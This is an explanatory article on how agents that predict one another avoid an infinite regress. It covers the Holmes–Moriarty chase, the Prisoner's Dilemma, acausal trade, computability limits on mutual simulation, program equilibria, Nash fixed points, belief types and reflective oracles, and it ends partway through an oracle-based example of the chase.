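# Recursive mutual modeling: how agents that predict one another avoid an infinite regress

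## What is the regress of mutual prediction?

Recursive mutual modeling occurs when agents each decide what to do by predicting one another. If A's choice depends on what B will do, and B's choice depends on what A will do, then A's model of B has to contain a model of A, which has to contain a model of B, and so on without a natural end. This chain is the regress of mutual prediction. Game theorists, logicians and philosophers have mostly studied it in two-person puzzles. More recently, writers on cooperation between parties that can never communicate have applied it to civilizations that simulate each other.

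The classic example comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story *The Final Problem*. The economist Oskar Morgenstern used it in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 article on foresight and economic equilibrium. Sherlock Holmes and Dr. Watson leave London on the boat train, and Professor Moriarty, who means to kill Holmes, reaches the platform just after it leaves. Holmes reasons that in Moriarty's place he would hire a special train and catch the fugitives at the port, where the boat always waits at least a quarter of an hour. So Holmes and Watson get off early, at Canterbury, and hide behind a pile of luggage while Moriarty's train passes.

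Morgenstern saw that the reasoning need not stop there. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen the early exit and stopped at the intermediate station too. Holmes, foreseeing that, would have stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty would then have gone to Dover as well. Morgenstern suggested that two such thinkers might never act at all, or that the weaker might as well surrender at Victoria Station before the train leaves. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2023) quotes his version, which predates John Maynard Keynes's better-known beauty contest comparison by eight years.

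The reasoning goes in a circle because the two men want opposite things. Moriarty wants to be at the station where Holmes is, and Holmes wants to be at the other one, so whichever stations they choose, one of them would have done better to choose differently. (Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann put numbers on the chase in 1944 and solved it by having each man choose at random with fixed odds.)

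In Conan Doyle's story, the chain of predictions stops early. Nesting depth is the number of models that lie inside one another. Holmes's model of Moriarty is at depth 1, and it contains, at depth 2, Moriarty's model of a Holmes who rides straight on to the boat. Moriarty reasons one level less deeply than Holmes and loses. Holmes attributes this to the limits of Moriarty's intelligence, which contradicts what he told Watson earlier on the same journey, that Moriarty was fully his intellectual equal. If Moriarty reasons as Holmes does, he also gets out at Canterbury, and Holmes is no safer there than at the port.

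The two men could instead be two civilizations, A and B, that are too far apart to exchange signals but each have enormous computing power. A wants to know what B would do, so it simulates B by building a model of B and stepping it forward. But B may be simulating A, written B(A). In that case, A is running A(B(A)). If B's simulation is faithful, the A inside it is also simulating B, so B is running B(A(B(A))), and so on.

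The agents simulate each other in order to strike a bargain. Suppose A cares above all that animals live well, and B cares about some kind of object that A finds pointless. A could make a few of the objects while B looks after some animals, and each would be better off by its own values. It is doubtful that anyone would bargain this way. Proving things about the other party may take less computation than simulating it, and widely shared norms may make it unnecessary to model any particular partner.

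### The game and the trade

Theorists usually study such bargains through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version without prisoners, in which two people each own a cap and would rather have the other's. Suppose that each player holds something worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other player. Each can keep it (defect) or give it away (cooperate), and neither learns the other's choice beforehand. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

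| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by keeping, and the same holds for B. Two players who follow this reasoning end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

There is no regress in this argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that keeping is better, so neither has to predict the other. The regress arises when a player makes the gift conditional, for instance by giving if and only if the other player is going to give. This policy is sensible because it avoids the worst outcome, 0, as long as the prediction is right. But to follow it, A has to predict what B will do, and if B has the same policy, that depends on what B expects A to do.

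Acausal trade is cooperation of this kind between parties that cannot communicate or affect each other: each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. *Acausal trade*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the idea to attempts to justify cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Douglas Hofstadter gave the name "superrationality" to cooperation among players who expect each other to reason alike. He imagined twenty strangers who can each ask for a billion dollars, but get it only if nobody else asks. If all twenty reason alike, the best policy is for each to ask with probability one in twenty, which leaves about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

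Partners in acausal trade may have different goals and designs. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, only reason to think it likely enough.

Each agent does need a partner who predicts well. Suppose that B gives if it predicts that A will give and keeps if it predicts that A will keep, and that B's prediction is right with probability *p*. If A gives, it can expect 3*p*. If A keeps, it has its own 1 and receives 3 if B predicted wrongly, so it can expect 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Giving is better when 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. This calculation treats the match between A's choice and B's prediction as a reason for A to give. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what an act causes, rejects that step because nothing A does now can change what B has predicted. Whether acausal trade makes sense depends largely on who is right about this.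 The favored view on LessWrong is updateless decision theory, on which an agent asks which decision procedure would be best to have and counts the effects of being predictable.

The trade requires predicting a predictor. If B gave to everyone, A could keep its gift and still collect 4, and if B gave to no one, A would be foolish to give. A has a reason to give only if B's gift depends on B's prediction of A, so A has to predict a prediction about itself. A could try to cheat by looking committed and then backing out at the last moment, but a good enough predictor would foresee that too.

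Some forms of acausal cooperation rely less on modeling any one partner. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a 2024 explainer, describes a policy of helping other agents' values whenever that is more efficient than helping one's own. The argument for it is that if one agent adopts the policy, many agents elsewhere who reason the same way would too. An agent following the policy still has to form some view of what those others value and how they decide.

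### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the regress often conflate three questions: whether the chain of beliefs is infinite, whether a computation that follows the chain would ever finish, and whether following it creates minds. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

Infinite chains of belief arise in everyday situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one student mentions it aloud, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers call this common knowledge. The students reach it without having to think through each level of the chain.

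The layers can change what people do. In a puzzle that goes back to the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, some diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe their faces. If there is one messy diner, she sees only clean faces and wipes her own at the first ring. If there are two, each waits through the first ring, expecting the other to act. When neither does, each realizes that the other must also see a messy face, and both wipe at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, it takes *k* rings. When there are two or more, everybody can already see that someone is messy before the cook speaks. With two, the announcement adds the next layer, because until then neither messy diner knew that the other knew.

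A chain of this sort can also have a short, finite description. One example is the sentence "each of us knows that the instructor will be late, and each of us knows that this whole sentence is true." By its first half, each student knows that the instructor will be late. By its second half, each student knows that the sentence is true, including its first half, so each knows that each knows about the instructor. Repeating this step gives the third layer and all the later ones, provided that the students draw the obvious conclusions from what they know.

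The logician Jon Barwise compared this circular account of common knowledge with the account that lists infinitely many separate layers. He agreed that the circular account is the better analysis of the everyday idea, but he showed that the two are not equivalent, although most people had assumed they were. The short sentence implies every layer, but a person who held every layer separately would not automatically have what the sentence describes. The two accounts coincide only under further assumptions, which Barwise judged false of knowledge but more plausible for the weaker notion of having information, at least in finite situations.

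Computation is different because a computation must finish before it can give an answer. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each is written to run the other and copy its move. A starts a copy of B, which starts a copy of A, and so on without end. Each copy waits for the one it started, so none ever chooses a move. If both programs cooperated or both defected, each would have copied the other as instructed, but they never reach either outcome.

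People often avoid this regress by not following it. The economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, which is where the other expects the first to go, and so on forever. But both love cappuccino and each knows the other does, so they meet at the coffee bar.

Whether following the chain creates minds depends on how an agent follows it. The couple in the store created nobody by thinking about each other, but a civilization that simulated another in full detail might. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, summarizes a 2018 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which artificial intelligences in separate universes simulate one another to trade. In that essay, a simulated copy of a conscious being is itself conscious, and an intelligence could make a thousand copies of someone and give them experiences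 the original never had. Heinen doubts that calculation can reproduce consciousness. He also argues that a perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, so the simulating intelligence could never observe it, because real universes cannot communicate. This second argument looks weak, since an intelligence is not cut off from a universe running on its own machines in the way that distant universes are cut off from each other. But anyone who accepts that a perfect simulation of a universe is real should accept that the people in it are real too.

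The length of the chain doesn't determine how many minds it contains. A simulation that stopped at depth 1, with no further simulations inside it, could hold billions of conscious beings if it covered a whole civilization in enough detail. The students' endless chain of knowledge contains no minds except their own.

Some writers on suffering care about this because, if simulated beings can suffer, an accurate simulation of a civilization would contain that civilization's illnesses and cruelties. The suffering would be a by-product of prediction rather than its aim. If each simulated civilization also simulated others, the total suffering might be far greater than in the outermost simulations alone, or hardly greater if the inner levels get only a small share of the computing power.

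How much the agents compute at the inner levels depends on how they end the regress, which they can do in several ways. They can look for a fixed point, a set of predictions and actions that stays the same when every agent responds to it. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) uses a test of this kind for games in which players take turns, eliminating any outcome whose prediction would lead a player to deviate from it. Agents can also replace simulation with proof, as does FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. They can keep simulating but give each level a small chance of acting without simulating further, so that the regress eventually stops. They can fix a maximum depth, as in the level-k thinking that Schipper and Zhou define, where a level-1 player responds to a simple guess about the opponent, a level-2 player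 responds to a level-1 player, and so on up to level k. Or they can include less detail in the model at each level, until the innermost is little more than a guess about what the other side usually does.

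## Can two agents each predict the other exactly?

One agent can predict another exactly by running every step of the other's decision process and then acting on the result, but two agents cannot do this to each other, because each would need more steps than the other.

Let *a* be the number of steps A takes to decide, and *b* the number B takes. If A runs B to the end before acting, A uses at least one step for each step of B, and at least one more to act on the answer. So *a* ≥ *b* + 1. If B decides the same way, *b* ≥ *a* + 1. Together these give *a* ≥ *a* + 2, which is false for every finite number.

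One agent can predict the other exactly if the other isn't predicting it back. If B takes 1,000 steps and ignores A, A can run B and act on step 1,001. Adding a third agent to the circle doesn't help. If A runs B, B runs C and C runs A, each needs more steps than the next, so A would need more steps than A, which is impossible. A faster computer doesn't help either, because the problem is the number of steps, not the time they take. If A's machine is a thousand times as fast as B's, A finishes its own steps sooner, but B still has to run every one of them to predict A.

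The pair of programs described earlier, each of which runs the other and copies its move, takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def A(opponent):
    return opponent(A)

def B(opponent):
    return opponent(B)
```

Evaluating `A(B)` calls `B(A)`, which calls `A(B)` again, and neither program can return a move without first calling the other. (In practice, Python stops with an error after about a thousand nested calls.) Against a program that always cooperates, A returns "cooperate" at once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes simulating the opponent as a strategy that seems natural but leads to an infinite regress when two such programs meet.

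### The agent who does the opposite

Prediction is harder still if one agent wants the other to be wrong. Someone who hears that he is about to turn his head left can turn it right instead. The predictor can avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, but this fails if the person can work it out himself.

Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, turned this into a proof. He imagined a predictor who tries to infer, from some body of information, which of two or more options a person will choose. The person meets three conditions:

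- He chooses rationally and is able to take any of the options.
- He cares more about escaping prediction than about the difference between his best and worst options.
- He knows what information the predictor has, and he can work out everything it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

If the predictor's information correctly implied that the other agent would take a particular option, that agent would work this out too and take a different one, so the implication would be false after all. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must either contain a mistake or imply no prediction.

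Scriven also considered ways the prediction might still succeed. The predictor might forecast that the person will do the opposite of whatever is forecast, but with many options this only identifies one he will avoid. Predicting percentages instead of single choices also fails, because if the predictor expects him to choose from the first half of the list 30% of the time, he can do so 70% of the time. A third party watching both of them could predict everything, but only if the person doesn't know what the third party knows or doesn't mind the third party being right. A guess could be correct, but Scriven did not count a lucky guess as a prediction, since the predictor would have no reason to be confident in it. He also applied the result to theology, claiming that under certain conditions there can be at most one omniscient god.

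The weak point is the third condition. A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that the proof needs both the predictor and the "avoider", the person trying to escape prediction, to have enough time. If the predictor cannot finish, its failure shows only that this predictor was too weak. If the avoider cannot finish, he never learns the prediction and cannot defy it. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other calculates. Scriven had assumed, without saying so, that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson named this the Compatibility Premise and found no reason to accept it.

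For any given avoider, a predictor could have enough computing power to finish, and for any given predictor, an avoider could have enough. It is easy to conclude by mistake that both could have enough against each other, but this does not follow. Similarly, there is a larger number than any given number, but two people cannot each name a number larger than the other's.

Suppose the avoider can take a million steps and the predictor two million. The avoider starts running the predictor, runs out of steps and falls back on some other way of choosing. The predictor can run all of this, including the avoider's unfinished attempt to run the predictor, and see what the avoider chooses. If the limits are reversed, the predictor runs out first and has to guess, and the avoider can work out the guess and do something else. When each has to run through all of the other's steps, the Compatibility Premise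 is false, by the counting argument.

Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit on his calculation, who postpones his choice until he has either copied the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. No predictor with a finite limit could predict his choice. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and then neither would ever stop unless the Compatibility Premise were true. They granted that an avoider's limit could be as high as anyone likes, but denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

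Their reply weakens Scriven's conclusion about human behavior, since some predictor can predict any avoider that has a limit. But this doesn't help an agent that needs to predict its equal, because a successful predictor might have to be much more powerful than that agent.

In 1950, in a two-part article on indeterminism in physics, Karl Popper had found limits on prediction that don't depend on a contrary motive. According to Scriven, these limits arise because a predicting computer is itself a physical system. Takács, who argues that an omniscient predictor cannot exist, reports that Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the logician Kurt Gödel's work. Counting steps is enough to show that a machine cannot predict itself by simulating its own run to the end, because it would need at least one more step than it takes.

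None of this shows that the world is undetermined. Rummens and Cuypers note that Popper himself separated determinism from the question of what science can predict. They distinguish a predictor inside the universe from an observer outside it. An outside observer could run A and B side by side without featuring in the calculations of either, but A and B each feature in the other's calculations.

### Players as Turing machines

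A clever enough A might instead read B's code and work out what it does without running it. Economists took up this possibility in the 1980s by modeling players as Turing machines, which are idealized computers with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

In *Modeling Rational Players*, a two-part article of 1987 and 1988, Ken Binmore supposed that such players might exchange their Gödel numbers before a game. A Gödel number encodes a machine's complete description as a single number, so each player would have the other's full code. Binmore wanted a rational player to be able to cope with opponents who reason differently from itself, and to exploit their mistakes. This standard is demanding because it covers every machine that anyone could write.

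Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, drew on Binmore and Luca Anderlini to show why no machine can meet this requirement in every game. One reason is that some machines never stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rubinstein gives a version for players. Suppose that a machine P could always tell whether its opponent would stop when playing against P. Then someone could build an opponent Q that runs P on Q's own code and does the opposite of what P predicts. Q would run forever if P predicted that it would stop, and stop if P predicted that it would run forever, so P would be wrong about Q in both cases.

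Rice's theorem extends the halting problem to program behavior in general. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that behavior. Cooperating with A is one such behavior. For any program X, we can build an opponent that runs X and cooperates if and only if X halts. If A could always tell whether its opponent would cooperate, A could therefore solve the halting problem.

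A can still analyze particular opponents. For example, A can be written to detect that a program whose only instruction is "cooperate" will cooperate. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works on every opponent.

Rubinstein also describes a machine that no other machine predicts correctly. It runs its opponent's program with its own code as the input, and if the opponent produces an answer, it produces a different one. This is Scriven's avoider written as a program. Lewis and Richardson would not have allowed it, since they insisted that every avoider has some limit, and a Turing machine has no limit on its time or tape. However, if the opponent never answers, the avoider never answers either.

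A game therefore needs a rule for players who never decide. Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which the player takes if its machine runs forever or produces something that isn't a legal move. He then asks whether a machine can choose a best response to each possible opponent. It can if the two default actions are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing its own action alone. The machine runs the opponent's machine and chooses a best response to the resulting action. If the run never ends, neither machine produces a move, so both players take their defaults, which are best responses to each other.

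With other defaults there may be no such machine. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty are Turing machines with each other's code and unlimited time to compute, and that anyone who never decides ends up at Dover. Moriarty can run Holmes's code and go to whichever station Holmes picks. If Holmes never picks one, both end up at Dover, so no program lets Holmes escape. But if Moriarty's default were Canterbury and Holmes's were still Dover, Holmes could run Moriarty's code and pick the other station, and he would always get away, even if neither man ever decided. The winner therefore depends on where each man ends up if he never decides, which the usual description of the chase leaves out.

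Rubinstein doubted that results like these are the best reason to study the limits of rationality. He thought the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and the ability to calculate and observe. That seems right for most real agents, which would run out of time long before they met an undecidable question. Still, extra computing power cannot remove the problem altogether. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, found that some strategies a Turing machine can play in repeated games have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

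### Recognizing a copy

Some programs predict each other exactly. Preston McAfee (1984) and John Howard (1988) independently described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. They note that Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in recursion theory, the branch of logic that studies what can be computed.

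The program needs a description of itself to compare with its opponent, which seems to bring back the regress. If it contained a complete copy of its own text, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Rubinstein explains a way around this using a program with four commands:

1. Write a certain text on the tape. The text consists of commands 2, 3 and 4.
2. Check that the opponent has four commands and that the last three match the text on the tape.
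3. Check that the opponent's first command is an instruction to write that same text.
4. Cooperate if both checks succeed, and otherwise defect.

The program never stores its first command, but it can still check the opponent's, because that command should be a fixed opening followed by the text already on the tape. The whole check takes a finite number of steps and doesn't involve running the opponent.

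When two copies of CliqueBot meet, each cooperates, and each could correctly predict that the other will. With the payoffs given earlier, both get 3. A player who submitted any other program against CliqueBot would get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

McAfee's result is much narrower than what Binmore was asking for. It shows that one particular program can safely cooperate with its copies, but not that the program can predict anyone else. Two versions of the program with a trivial difference in their code would defect against each other. Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, even between machines that could read each other.

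Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, restricted the opponents less severely. He assumed that two players use computable algorithms and that these algorithms are common knowledge. He showed that the players can act rationally if they play only games from a certain solvable class, against opponents whose algorithms are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. These players do not face the contrarian programs that defeat a universal predictor.

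### What the agents have to give up

The most important limit on mutual simulation comes from counting steps. Two agents cannot both predict each other exactly by deterministically simulating the other step by step until it decides, because each would have to take more steps than the other. This holds however much computing power they have, even if neither has contrarian motives or faces an undecidable question. The argument fails if the prediction can be inexact, the process can be random, or the simulation can skip steps or stop early.

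An agent that has some chance of acting at once instead of simulating is not deterministic. A can run a copy of B that happens to stop early, but the real B may draw different random numbers and act differently, so A gets a sample of B's behavior, not a guaranteed prediction. If an agent has a maximum simulation depth, prediction is not mutual at the innermost level, where one agent acts on an assumption about the other. If A uses a cruder model of B, its prediction is not exact, but the model can take fewer steps than B does.

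An agent can predict another exactly without simulating it step by step if it can prove what the other will do. A short proof can establish the result of a long computation, though by Rice's theorem no proof method can do this for every program. Agents can also look for a fixed point, where their actions and predictions are consistent with each other, instead of trying to work out one action before the other.

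## Can the regress be solved as a fixed point?

Agents can look for a fixed point, a set of predictions that would stay true if everybody believed them, instead of following the chain of predictions to its end. At a fixed point, thinking one level further changes nothing. A Nash equilibrium is such a point, because each player's action is a best response to a correct prediction of the others' actions.

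In Conan Doyle's chase, every pair of definite stations fails this test, because one of the two men would always want to switch. Morgenstern still treated the chase as an unsolved puzzle in 1935, as the economist Sakai recounts, although von Neumann had published his central theorem on two-person games seven years earlier. In their joint book of 1944 the two men gave each outcome a number, which stands for Moriarty's gain and Holmes's loss:

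| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gains 100 if he catches Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes reaches Dover and escapes to the Continent. If Holmes gets off early while Moriarty stays on the train, the chase is undecided.

The way out of the circle is to predict odds instead of actions. Let *m* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover and *h* the probability that Holmes does. Moriarty can then expect:

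- 100*h* if he goes to Dover
- −50*h* + 100(1 − *h*), or 100 − 150*h*, if he stops at Canterbury

These are equal when *h* = 0.4. If Holmes were more likely than that to go to Dover, Moriarty would go there too, and if he were less likely, Moriarty would stop at Canterbury. Holmes's expected loss is 150*m* − 50 if he goes to Dover and 100 − 100*m* if he gets off at Canterbury, and these are equal when *m* = 0.6. So Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, and Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6.

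This pair of odds passes the test. If Moriarty knows Holmes's odds, his expected payoff is 40 at either station, so he has no reason to change his own odds. Holmes likewise has no reason to change his if he knows Moriarty's. The probability that they end up at the same station is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* quotes the 1944 verdict that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria. He escapes outright 16% of the time. In the remaining 36%, he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, which is the most likely of the four outcomes and the one that happens in Conan Doyle's story.

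To find these odds, each man needed only the four numbers in the table and the assumption that the other would also play the equilibrium, so neither had to model the other's reasoning.

It is less clear what the odds mean. When Holmes plays his part, Moriarty does equally well by going to Dover for certain, so he gains nothing by choosing exactly 0.6. But 0.6 protects him, because it gives him an expected payoff of 40 whatever Holmes does, and at any other odds a Holmes who knew them could hold him to less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), theorists disagree about whether such players actually use a randomizing device or whether the odds express the opponent's uncertainty about a definite choice. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, offers another reading, in which the odds are the fraction of a large population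 that always takes one action, while the rest always take the other. That reading suits games that many people play many times better than it suits Holmes's single train journey.

The interpretation of the 0.6 matters for agents that simulate one another. If Moriarty has already settled on a station and the 0.6 only measures Holmes's ignorance, a good enough simulation of Moriarty would reveal the station, but if he tosses a weighted coin on the platform, even a perfect simulation would reveal only the odds.

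### Why a solution always exists

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomize. His proof used a fixed-point theorem, and a version he published in 1951 shows why randomizing matters.

Suppose each player starts with any odds over their actions, then shifts some probability toward the actions that would do better than their current mixture, with the size of each shift depending on how much better the action would do. This rule turns any combination of odds into another, and a small change in the starting odds makes only a small change in the result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to rules like this. If a rule moves the points of a solid shape with no holes, without tearing it or moving any point outside it, at least one point stays where it was. At that point no action does better than the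 mixture the player is already using, so the odds are an equilibrium.

For Holmes and Moriarty the shape is a square, with *m* along one side and *h* along the other. At each of its four corners, both men have settled on a particular station. A rule that only moves between corners can cycle forever, as their reasoning did, but a continuous rule that maps the whole square to itself must leave at least one point fixed.

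The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach it by adjusting its odds step by step. Reasoning upward one level at a time approaches an equilibrium in some games, but here it would cycle through the corners forever.

### Packing the chain into types

Holmes and Moriarty know what each other wants, but players often don't. Each player then has beliefs about the other's payoffs, beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. In a three-part article published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi represented all of this compactly by giving each player a "type", which specifies what the player wants and the probability the player assigns to each possible type of the other players.

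Harsanyi used types for uncertainty about payoffs, but they can also describe uncertainty about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game in which Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if they end up at up and left or at down and right, and otherwise each gets nothing. Suppose there are two possible types of each player:

| Type | Action | Belief about the other player |
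|---|---|---|
| **Ann 1** | up | 90% Bob 1, 10% Bob 2 |
| **Ann 2** | down | 30% Bob 1, 70% Bob 2 |
| **Bob 1** | left | 80% Ann 1, 20% Ann 2 |
| **Bob 2** | right | 100% Ann 2 |

If Ann is of the first type, she thinks it 90% likely that Bob will play left. She also thinks it 90% likely that Bob is 80% sure she will play up, and 90% likely that Bob is 80% sure that she is 90% sure he will play left. The table's four rows determine her beliefs at every further level, without end, just as the circular sentence about the late instructor contained an endless chain.

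Not every chain of beliefs fits into a table with four rows, and Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir asked in 1985 whether types could capture them all. They started from complete chains, requiring only that the levels of each chain not contradict one another. They showed that, under some technical conditions, a complete chain is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the facts and the other player's complete chains. If *S* is the set of possible facts and *T* the set of all types, then *T* corresponds one-to-one to the set of all probability distributions over *S* and *T* together. The set of types is therefore a fixed point, and describing a player by a type loses none of the levels.

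Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a limit to this in 2006. They used "assume" for a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, Bob is right about her, so she has to regard his assumption as correct. If she doesn't, Bob is wrong about her, so she has to regard his assumption as wrong. Both cases are contradictory, so no type of Ann can have this belief.

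They proved that something similar happens whenever players can express their beliefs in a language at least as rich as first-order logic. However many types a model contains, Ann and Bob can describe a belief that no type in it holds. This doesn't contradict Mertens and Zamir, whose types assign probabilities only to a well-behaved family of events.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Types and equilibria describe beliefs that fit together, but they don't explain how players come to have them. One answer is that players learn by watching each other. Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly. Each starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the other might be using, revises them after every round, and always does what is best given its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated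 game. The main condition, which they called a grain of truth, is that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

The condition is hard to meet even if a player considers a great many strategies, because the other player is also working out a best response to its own beliefs, and that best response has to be on the first player's list.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever. Each player has the same list of strategies that its opponent might use. For each round *t*, the list includes a strategy that cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also includes one that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, its best plan is to cooperate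 until it thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That plan is on the list, so each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, which means both have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

This no longer holds if we add Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected, and who thinks the opponent may be playing Tit for Tat, can have good reason to cooperate again and see whether the opponent starts cooperating again too. Neither Tit for Tat nor any of the original strategies does this, so the best response is no longer on the list.

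Adding the missing strategy to B's list may not be enough, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The longer list changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best response, which may now be missing from A's list. Adding that one changes A's best response, and so on. The regress has moved from the players' predictions to their lists of possible strategies, and it ends only with a list that already contains the best responses of players who consider the strategies on it.

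John Nachbar showed in 1997, and again in a 2005 article, how hard such a list is to find. His result covers repeated games that resemble the chase, in which no action is always best and a player with a predictable action does worse. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize it as four conditions that no list of strategies can satisfy together:

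- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The list stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomizing strategy, the list has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed minimum chance.
- Each player always has a nearly best response on the list.

A simplified version of the chase, repeated every day, shows that Moriarty cannot be broad-minded, quick to learn and deterministic all at once. Suppose he is all three, so that his best plan, given his beliefs, picks a definite station each day based on what has happened so far. Holmes could work out where that plan sends Moriarty and go to the other station. This strategy is only a small modification of Moriarty's own plan, so a broad-minded Moriarty would have given it some weight. He would then learn to predict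 Holmes and start catching him. But Holmes, like Scriven's avoider, always goes to the station Moriarty's plan does not pick, so Moriarty never catches him, which is a contradiction.

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by another route. They added a tiny random amount to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only if two actions seem exactly equally good, and the random amounts give an exact tie probability zero, so the players don't randomize. If they also predicted each other correctly, one of them could exploit the other's definite choice, so at least one of them is either predicting badly or not acting on its predictions. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years from Kalai and Lehrer's article for anyone to find a list of strategies that had a grain of truth and was more than a toy example.

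### An oracle that sometimes flips a coin

The solution began with *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step, even if no program could work out the answer. The usual example is an oracle for the halting problem. It doesn't help players who both have one, because it can answer questions about ordinary programs but not, in general, about programs that use the oracle themselves.

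A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use it. Each question names a program *M*, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer either way, and it may choose at random.

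*M* may query the same oracle, even about itself. This seems to allow the contrarian who defeated every predictor in Rubinstein's examples. Suppose *M* asks the oracle whether *M* outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because *M* would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong, because *M* would always output 1.

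But the oracle can also answer yes with some probability *q*, in which case *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were more than half, the rules would require the oracle always to answer yes, making 1 − *q* equal to 0. If it were less than half, the oracle would always have to answer no, making it 1. So *q* must be ½. *M* then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random, much as Holmes tosses a coin to escape Moriarty. *M* still does the opposite of whatever answer it gets, but this causes no contradiction because a random answer isn't a prediction.

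A player can use the oracle to choose an action without running its opponent. Rescale the payoffs in the chase so that Moriarty gets 1 for catching Holmes, 1/3 for an undecided chase and 0 if Holmes escapes, and let Holmes get 1 minus whatever Moriarty gets. Moriarty writes a short program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (what he expects at Dover − what he expects at Canterbury).

He asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 more than half the time, and goes to Dover if the answer is yes. The program has to refer to Holmes's decision, but Holmes also decides by asking the oracle a single question, so no program has to wait for an endless simulation to finish.

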